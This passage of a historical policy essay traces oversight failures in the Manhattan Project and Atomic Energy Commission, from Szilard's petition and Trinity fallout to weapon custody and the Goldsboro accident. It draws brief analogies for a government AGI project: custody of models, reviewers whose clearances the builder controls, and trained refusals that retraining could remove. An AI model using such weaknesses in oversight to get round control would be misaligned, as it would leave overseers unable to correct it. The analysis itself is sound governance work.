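The strongest objections came from scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had done much of the early work on plutonium. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired a group there that included Leo Szilard, one of the first people to think of an atomic bomb. In the Franck Report of June 1945, the group opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and they thought international control would be much harder to achieve if the United States were the first to use the bomb in war.

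Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director and Karl's brother, sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with his own doubts about it. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers were Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all leading figures in building the bomb. On 16 June they recommended early military use and advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon first. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and they said they had no special competence in politics or military affairs. The Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice on 21 June.

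Szilard tried again with a petition to Truman dated 17 July, which about 70 project scientists signed. It asked him to publish detailed surrender terms and to weigh the arms race that using the bomb might start. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the date of the order to drop the bomb. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Stimson's staff considered the question already settled and did not forward the petition. Truman was at the Potsdam conference and never saw it.

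The petition might not have changed Truman's mind even if he had read it. But the scientists could reach him only through the officer whose plans they opposed, and secrecy rules kept them from going to Congress or the newspapers.

### What secrecy kept from Congress

Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944, hidden in an innocuous clause that only eight members understood. The group was the same size as today's Gang of Eight, but its members approved most of the project's budget that year as well as being told about it.

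The War Department turned away other members of Congress. Senator Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime waste, dropped his questions about the project at Stimson's request, but warned him in writing in March 1944 that the department would bear responsibility for any waste. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote in a memo (Patterson 1945) that he had persuaded Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee on military spending, to put off a visit to check stories of waste. Patterson had also asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, to let the department move money from other accounts into a fund called "Expediting Production", part of which was for the bomb.

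Hiding the project's cost, about $2 billion, gave officials a reason to want the bomb used, because they would eventually have to account for the money. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded and would investigate nothing else if it failed. Makhijani concludes that by then the project had its own momentum, regardless of what Germany was doing.

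Truman learned a little about the project when he became President on 12 April and got his first full briefing on 25 April. He had about 45 minutes with Stimson and Groves to take in a 23-page memo by Groves, and he complained that he did not like reading papers. Stimson's three-page paper covered the danger to civilisation and the need for international control. Groves had already written to Stimson and Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be" Japan.

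### What secrecy did not stop

Groves's security kept Germany and Japan from learning how far the project had got, but it failed to stop spying by the Soviet Union, then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had cleared British security and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, also passed on secrets. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

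When the project's officials wrote its internal history in 1944, they believed that quick action had kept any substantial information from leaking, according to Aftergood (2014), *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. They did not know about Fuchs's espionage. Compartments could not keep the bomb's design from Fuchs, because he needed to know about it to do his job. Oppenheimer had also insisted that scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work across divisions, because solving the design problems depended on it.

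In July 1945, Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than nearly all of Congress did. Compartmentalization had kept the 1943 target discussion from Hans Bethe, but it had not kept the bomb's design from the Soviets.

### Who judged the dangers

The project had no outside safety reviewer. Physicists who were designing the bomb also judged whether it could ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that could set off more fusion. Bethe calculated that the reaction would not spread, because the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

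Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. They found that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but they thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The physicists were among the best in the world, and they were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody without a stake in the project had checked their answer before the test.

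Fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion, was a more ordinary danger, and the project handled it worse. The first test, code-named Trinity, was held in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The project's doctors, led by Stafford Warren and Louis Hempelmann, placed radiation monitors in the surrounding area and had soldiers ready to evacuate ranches. They could advise a delay, but Groves had the authority to order one. He feared that an evacuation would expose the secret, and he wanted a result in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. The test went ahead after a 90-minute delay for rain.

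Nobody had warned the people who lived nearby, some of them within 20 miles. The Army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. Monitors found high radiation in several inhabited places, but the Army evacuated nobody. Five days later Warren told Groves that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a band about 90 miles long and 30 miles wide. He recommended that any similar test take place where nobody lived within 150 miles.

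Full dose studies came much later. In 2010 researchers for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the level allowed today, and that earlier studies had left out the radioactive material people had breathed, eaten and drunk. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute tried to account for that exposure in 2020 and estimated that the fallout had probably caused up to several hundred cancers in New Mexico, mostly of the thyroid. Their estimate is very uncertain, partly because the project had collected little data at the time. In 2025 Congress extended federal compensation to New Mexicans exposed to the fallout.

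Groves was also a poor judge of evidence about radiation. In May, Oppenheimer had warned Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, about radiological dangers. Yet on 30 July Groves told Marshall that troops could enter the area of an explosion within half an hour. In late August he and an Army doctor dismissed Japanese reports of radiation sickness as propaganda. Farrell went to Hiroshima in September and reported that the Japanese accounts were essentially correct.

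### The order and the halt

Army Air Forces commanders did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authorisation. Groves drafted the order, Marshall and Stimson approved it at Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July. It directed the airmen to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and further bombs on the listed targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff".

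Under that wording, the speed of production determined the pace of the attacks. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. The bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August, which killed at least 39,000, required no further decision from Washington. Planners did not assume that two bombs would be enough. Wellerstein (2020), in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*, explains that the bomb gained its reputation for ending the war only after Japan's final surrender offer.

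Truman may not have understood what his subordinates had arranged. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram that gave the date of the first bomb "of tested type" as about 6 August and the second as about 24 August. It left out the uranium bomb, a different and untested design that would be ready at nearly the same time as the first of these. Truman wrote in his journal the next day that the target would be "a purely military one". Most scholars doubt that he meant this literally, but Wellerstein thinks he did and was wrong.

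On 10 August Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop after 17 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but Wellerstein finds that he was doing all he could to have the next bomb ready and was one of a group of generals pressing for its use.

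The halt held until Japan surrendered. The President had authority over the bomb all along, but he exercised that authority only after two attacks under an order written by the builder. The Army lost control of the project itself under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

Another check had weakened before the first attack. Under the Quebec Agreement, the United States and Britain could not use the bomb against others without each other's consent, which gave Britain the only formal veto held by anyone outside the American chain of command. Britain consented in July, but the Interim Committee had already recommended cancelling the consent requirement.

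### Did the organisation or the war decide?

Several historians think Truman inherited the decision to use the bomb. Burr quotes Barton Bernstein's view that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use it, and Norris's description of a decision "not to override previous plans". Malloy attributes the choice of cities to the momentum of earlier technical decisions and to officials' wish to use the bomb quickly for military and diplomatic reasons. On these accounts, the people who built the bomb had also planned its use, and by the time Truman took office he would have had to make a deliberate effort to stop them.

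Other historians emphasise the war or the diplomacy around it. Richard Frank and Robert Maddox argue from intercepted Japanese messages that Tokyo was not close to surrender in July. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare, and Alperovitz believes the wish to impress the Soviet Union strongly influenced that choice. Bernstein fits neither camp completely, since he also thinks Truman's main aim was to end the war quickly and that intimidating the Soviets was a bonus.

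The bombing of Japan before August 1945 is strong evidence that the war mattered more than the project's organisation in the decision to use the atomic bomb. American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo in March, in raids that Groves had no part in. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the Twentieth Air Force planned to destroy every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946. Commanders who were already destroying cities would probably have used an atomic bomb even if a civilian agency had built it.

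The organisation had more influence on how the United States used the bomb. Groves's committee set the criteria for choosing target cities, and Groves drafted the order that made a second attack automatic. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August would have been enough to make Japan surrender, and that the United States could have avoided bombing Nagasaki if Washington had kept tight control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. Maddox disagrees, arguing that Japanese hardliners could have explained away a single bomb. Even if he is right about the hardliners, nobody weighed that argument between the two attacks, because the order of 25 July did not require it.

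## The Atomic Energy Commission: a civilian builder for a military customer

When the war ended, the Army still owned the bombs, the factories and the secrets. War Department lawyers had drafted a bill to replace the wartime arrangement, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, put atomic energy under a part-time board, with a full-time Administrator and a deputy to manage daily operations. Serving officers could hold any of these posts. Groves, Bush and Conant testified for the bill, but many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and hurried the bill through it. The Senate held it up because some provisions looked like "backdoors" to continued military influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

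Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut offered a rival bill that gave the top posts to civilians. Truman came to support it, the House passed an amended version by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed the compromise on 1 August 1946. The act was an attempt to separate the people who built the bomb from the people who would use it.

### What the Act changed

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. nuclear program to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission owned all the country's uranium-235 and plutonium, the plants that made them and the finished weapons.

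The armed forces became a customer with unusual rights. The Commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of officers on anything the committee considered relevant to weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final. A member of the armed forces had to run the Commission's Division of Military Application. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave scientific advice.

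Congress also gave itself a larger role than it had during the war. Nine senators and nine representatives formed a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber.

The secrecy rules were harsher than the Army's critics had wanted. According to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress replaced a section of McMahon's original bill on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control". The new section defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data was secret even if no official had classified it and the government didn't own it. It was "born secret", as people later put it, and stayed secret until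 the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The rules also shut out Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. A similar law for AGI could make a company's own research notes secret even if it had no government contract.

Two gaps remained. Congress named no outside body to review safety, so the Commission set health standards for its own plants and tests. The President could also order the Commission to deliver any quantity of weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it, without the consent of Congress or the commissioners.

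### Who held the bombs

Custody means physical possession of a weapon, not the right to order its use. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), is the Pentagon's account of how custody changed hands. It begins with a very small stockpile. In April 1947 Truman learned that there were about 13 weapons, none of them assembled, and that no competent team was ready to assemble them.

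The services asked for custody of the bombs almost at once. In November 1947 the head of the Military Liaison Committee wrote to David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, that the armed forces needed to hold the completed weapons to be ready to use them. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the scientists improved the designs by inspecting the stockpile. The officers answered that a commander cannot rely on a weapon his men have never handled, and that a function with "two masters" is more likely to fail in a crisis.

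In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in America under civilian guard. On 21 July James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, citing public policy, the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. According to Forrestal, Truman said he might reconsider after the November election.

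Truman and his successors then gave way in stages:

| Year | What happened to custody |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman sent bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, in military hands |
| 1951 | Truman gave the Air Force a small number of nuclear cores, for Guam |
| 1953 | Eisenhower released enough cores for about half the assemblies the military held |
| 1955 | Eisenhower sent larger weapons to military bases but kept those above 600 kilotons in Commission custody |
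| 1959 | Eisenhower gave the Pentagon every weapon at a military base or at sea, about 82% of the stockpile |
| 1967 | Lyndon Johnson transferred the rest |

The commissioners had little say in the first transfer of cores. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for them and called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when they met on 6 April 1951.

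By then there was little separation in practice. One permanent storage site had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under civilian supervision. The Commission had no plan to staff the sites any other way. In 1956 it stopped posting civilians on ships to guard the largest bombs and named the ships' captains as its custodians. Eisenhower also approved a procedure under which senior regional commanders could declare an emergency and trigger the transfer of every finished weapon. In 1960 the government moved that power up to the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority.

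Military planners wanted to launch within minutes, and civilian custody was an obstacle. Engineers also began to seal the nuclear core inside the weapon, so the two could no longer be stored separately, and to mount warheads permanently on missiles. The stockpile grew to about 12,300 weapons by 1959. In 1966 the Commission itself proposed giving up custody of the last few per cent of weapons, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. None of these steps needed an Act of Congress, because the 1946 law had left the decision to the President. Electronic locks inside warheads later gave some of the control that civilian custody had provided.

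A civilian agency might keep custody of an AI model more easily than of a bomb, because people can use a model on a server thousands of miles away, while a bomb has to be near the aircraft that will drop it. But the agency would face the old argument over custody again as soon as commanders wanted the model on ships, or on networks that had to work when communications failed.

### The hydrogen bomb

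In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Truman announced the news on 23 September. Strauss (1949) claimed in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that his memorandum to his fellow commissioners then started the debate about a much larger weapon, the "super". Atomic bombs release energy by splitting heavy atoms. The super would use one to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused. Because deuterium was cheap, the size of the explosion would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

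Lilienthal asked the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the Commission should begin an all-out effort to build the super. The members met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, among others. The General Advisory Committee (1949) urged the Commission to consider more plants for bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, but all eight members present opposed a crash programme for the super. They thought an energetic effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it.

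They differed over how firmly to renounce the super. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever make one. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, America could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the super "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They believed the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

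The commissioners split three to two over developing the hydrogen bomb, or "super bomb", according to the memorandum Lilienthal sent Truman on 9 November 1949 (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed development at that time. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the weapon with the Pentagon's agreement. Dean objected to renouncing it mainly because the Soviet Union might then have a monopoly. All five accepted that, compared with making more atomic bombs, building super bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

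Unlike Szilard's 1945 petition, the committee's report reached Truman. It arrived within about ten days, along with the commissioners' arguments on both sides. The Commission normally decided itself which weapons to develop, after consulting the Pentagon, but its members referred this question to Truman because they thought it was too large for them to decide.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb also lobbied Truman. Congress had created the Joint Committee to oversee the Commission, but the committee's leaders wanted the Commission to move faster. McMahon, its chairman and the sponsor of the civilian-control law, pressed for a crash programme, and a group of members returned from Los Alamos and Berkeley enthusiastic about the weapon. *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* answers the bomb's opponents at length. Edwin Johnson, another committee member,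 gave away the secret by discussing the weapon on television in November. The Joint Chiefs advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb while the United States did not. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained of "being blitzed".

Truman referred the question to Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense. They met with him on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's account, and he decided to go ahead. His letter to Lilienthal that day, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (Truman, 1950), directed the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. The Commission and the Pentagon would jointly set the scale and pace of the work, so the military customer gained a formal share in running the project. Truman also forbade the release of any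 further official information about it without his approval.

Truman's (1950) *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* publicly announced only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". The paper in which his advisers recommended the directive, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the possibility that a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions that followed. The only way to establish feasibility was to build a device and explode it, so those decisions could hardly stay open for long. An AGI project would face the same problem if its leaders claimed to be training a model only to see what it could do.

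The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, with several hundred times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. York compared the two programmes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and judged the advisory committee's advice basically correct. His view carries weight because he had directed a laboratory that designed these weapons. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and built the bomb anyway. But the advisers' case did not depend wholly on Soviet restraint, since they also expected the American atomic stockpile to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack.

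### An adviser loses his clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been the Joint Committee's executive director until that year, wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Strauss was by then the Commission's chairman, and its general manager was Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945. Nichols signed the list of charges against Oppenheimer, which covered his past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

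A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that he had signed a statement against the programme itself, not just a crash effort. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commissioners agreed, four to one, with Smyth dissenting.

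The commissioners in the majority based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, and denied punishing him for his advice. Some of that evidence was damaging, since he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. But the case had included a charge about the hydrogen bomb from the start, and the Commission's other advisers could see that. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

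Congress had barred the President from dismissing commissioners at will, but it gave the scientific advisers no similar protection against losing their access to secrets, which the Commission controlled. A safety reviewer on a government AGI project would be in the same position if the builder issued the clearances.

### The Commission judges its own tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Commission exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada. Its laboratories designed most of them, its officials decided when the weather was safe enough for a test, its staff and contractors measured the fallout, and its press office told the public what the measurements meant. The medical experts also worked inside the Commission. Hewlett and Duncan recount in *Atomic Shield* that physical scientists so dominated the early Commission that it had no director of biology and medicine until October 1947.

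Before the first Nevada test, the Commission distributed handbills telling people outside the test range to expect no danger. On 19 May 1953 a shot code-named Harry sent heavy fallout over St. George, Utah, and officials asked residents to stay indoors for a few hours. That spring, ranchers in the region lost more than 4,000 sheep. Some of the veterinarians who first examined the animals suspected radiation, but the Commission announced in January 1954 that fallout had not killed them. The ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them ordered a new trial after finding that government lawyers and officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court reversed him.

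The Commission could give bad advice without intending harm. Its monitors concentrated on radiation reaching the body from outside. They paid much less attention to iodine-131, which settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Harold Knapp, a scientist on the Commission's staff, calculated in the early 1960s that infants in parts of Utah could have received very large doses this way. Colleagues argued against publishing his findings, which appeared in 1963, after above-ground testing in Nevada had ended. The Commission was also under pressure to keep to its test schedule. At a February 1955 meeting, Commissioner Thomas Murray told his colleagues that nothing must interfere with that year's tests.

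Later studies found harm, though less in some respects than many residents believed:

- University of Utah researchers reported in 1990 a weak overall link between fallout and leukaemia deaths in Utah. The link was stronger for people under 20 in the years of heaviest fallout.
- In 1993 another Utah team reported on about 2,500 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. They found 19 thyroid tumours, some of them benign, and estimated that fallout had caused between 1 and 12 of them.
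- The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that Nevada fallout had given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, with some of the highest doses far away, in Idaho and Montana. Its estimate of the resulting thyroid cancers, over the lifetimes of everyone exposed, ran from about 11,000 to 212,000.

The range is so wide partly because nobody measured most of the doses at the time. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible both for measuring them and for completing the tests. Nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in ten of the first 24 cases, but an appeals court overturned the ruling because the law protects such policy choices from lawsuits. Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers.

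### Promoter and regulator

The 1946 Act had made private nuclear power practically impossible because only the government could own the fuel. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) opened the field to companies and required the Commission both to encourage the industry and to license its reactors. The Joint Committee also played a significant part in encouraging peaceful uses, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*.

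The conflict appeared almost immediately, in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's own panel of reactor safety experts reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the design was safe at that site. The Commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the panel in law and requiring the Commission to publish the panel's reports on licence applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a significant release of radiation outside the plant.

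In hearings that began in 1972, some government researchers testified that the Commission's rules for emergency cooling were inadequate. In 1974 Congress divided the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Energy Department, took over research and the weapons plants. Congress did not give the regulator authority over those plants, so the agency that built the warheads went on judging the safety of its own plants until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a purely advisory body.

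## Two nuclear safety records: warheads and submarine reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear warheads for the armed forces, as well as the reactors that drive submarines and aircraft carriers. It shared responsibility for both with the Pentagon, as the Energy Department does today. No American warhead has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. But engineers at the warhead laboratories spent the 1970s and 1980s trying to get safety devices into weapons that the services already held, and in 1990 nearly half the stockpile still lacked them. The reactor programme did better with less separation of roles. A single office designs, approves and inspects naval reactors and trains their crews, and no reactor accident has killed anyone aboard an American ship at sea. The reactor programme is the case most likely to suggest that a military AGI project could safely review itself.

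### Always and never

A commander wants a warhead to explode every time he has a valid order to use it, and never at any other time. Designers cannot fully satisfy both demands, because each switch added to prevent an accidental explosion must also close when the weapon is used, and it might fail to. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, and it is a central theme of *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents.

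The first bombs avoided the dilemma because crews kept the nuclear core separate from the weapon until they needed it. Sealing the core inside removed that protection, and it had also helped to end civilian custody. The Joint Chiefs called the remaining risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and in August 1958 a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The Commission had sounded just as sure in its handbills about fallout. The documents are in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

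Engineers were less confident. Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, surveyed the problem in February 1959. Carl Carlson, the young physicist who apparently wrote the survey, had to collect accident records from military services that were reluctant to share them. He recommended a regular channel for reporting accidents to the Commission, which means that the builder did not reliably know what was going wrong with its weapons once the military had them. Carlson thought that as long as the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use, safety would be a matter of "playing percentages". He also feared that other countries, or the United States itself, might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

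In the same month, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, wrote that an accidental detonation was extremely unlikely and that safety had to be balanced against reliability and quick reaction. He objected to some existing safety equipment, including the lanyards that pulled out a bomb's safing pins during arming.

### Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The break-up triggered some of the steps a crew would have taken to drop them.

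On the first bomb, the lanyards Power had complained about pulled out the safing pins, and a generator began to supply electricity. A parachute opened, the arming sequence ran, and the bomb landed almost intact. The arm/safe switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. Wellerstein's *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (Nuclear Secrecy, 2013) describes a Sandia video about the accident that Schlosser obtained.

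The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact with the ground turned the arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

Sandia's analysts reported within weeks that the switch in the first bomb had worked as designed. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, was harsher in a memo that Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) dates to 1969. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones found that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had no effect in the air and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two others, leaving only a low-voltage switch. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have sent that switch the signal to arm. The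 two accounts agree on the facts, but Jones argued that one simple switch was too little protection for a bomb that aircraft carried on routine alert flights. The National Security Archive adds that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

The Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock for seven more years, according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). It stopped after B-52s crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, scattering plutonium both times.

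As a safety measure, the Air Force kept a B-52 circling over the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed on the base and its weapons had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, just as it would in a real attack. He concluded that backups can create new kinds of accident, and that organisations with secrets and careers to protect learn less from near misses than they should.

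### Coded locks

Unauthorised use was a worry alongside accidents. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, in some cases with only one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. Sandia had been working on an electrical lock that would keep a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. The committee pressed for it, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, now called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

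Many officers disliked the locks, because a code that failed to arrive in wartime would make the weapon useless. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy's missile submarines went without such a lock for decades. A panel of physicists noted in 1990 that although the order to launch came from outside the submarine, the crew could launch without outside information. The Navy added a code later in the 1990s.

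Congress, the laboratory and the President imposed the locks on the military. A lock gives little protection if its user chooses the code. Trained refusals in an AGI model would likewise give little protection if the agency using the model also held its weights and could retrain it.

### One in a million

After Palomares and Thule, the government put numbers on "never". Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set limits in letters to the Commission in March and April 1968. The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), reprints them:

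- In ordinary storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In a crash, fire or other abnormal event, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the high explosive around the core goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts has to ensure this without an added safety device.

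Testing the second limit directly would require crashing a million bombs, so Sandia's engineers looked for a design whose risk they could calculate. In 1972 they developed what became known as enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It puts the parts that fire the warhead inside a sealed barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when the operator enters a specific coded signal, and the other closes only when the bomb's motion, such as its spin or trajectory, matches a real flight.

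Tests and analysis suggested that fewer than one in a thousand accidents would get past a single strong link. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But a fire could overheat both links at once, so they might not fail independently. Sandia therefore added a weak link, a component that the bomb needs in order to explode. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the bomb before the strong links fail.

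The physicists on the 1990 panel considered the system simple and fairly inexpensive, but they warned that nobody could confirm odds of one in a million for every possible accident. The figure covers only the accidents engineers have thought of.

### Seventeen years to reach half the stockpile

The first weapon with the new system, a version of the Air Force's B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. Older weapons were harder to make safe. Schlosser describes how Sandia's engineers tested bomb components by burning and crushing them, and found that charred circuit board material could conduct electricity. Stan Spray, one of the engineers, took burned boards to briefings to show officials how a fire might create an electrical path around a safety switch. Robert Peurifoy, another Sandia engineer, spent years pressing for refits.

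A 1987 Sandia history by R. N. Brodie, which the National Security Archive obtained, covers the same years. A review in the mid-1970s concluded that the laboratories could not predict when some accidents would set off a nuclear explosion, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. Taking this seriously might have meant replacing the whole stockpile. Senior officials decided instead that they could order more studies and wait for better weapons, because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Sandia's staff found this attitude disturbing and named four weapons that needed urgent attention: two types of bomb, the Genie air-to-air rocket and the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but Brodie still listed the same four as a concern in the 1980s.

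A presidential task group found in 1985 that the government had identified ways to improve stockpile safety in 1973 and had not begun to modify weapons until 1984. By 1990, 52% of the stockpile had the new electrical system. Several things caused the delay:

- The refit programme had a limited budget, and the government gave priority to producing new weapons.
- Officials expected to retire many old weapons soon, so refitting them looked wasteful, but new weapons arrived slowly and the old ones stayed.
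- Commanders wanted bombers and missiles ready to launch within minutes.
- Pentagon policy asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put military needs first whenever the two conflicted.

The second reason was sensible for any one weapon in a given year, but over ten years it left thousands of weapons below one of the Pentagon's own standards.

### The Drell panel

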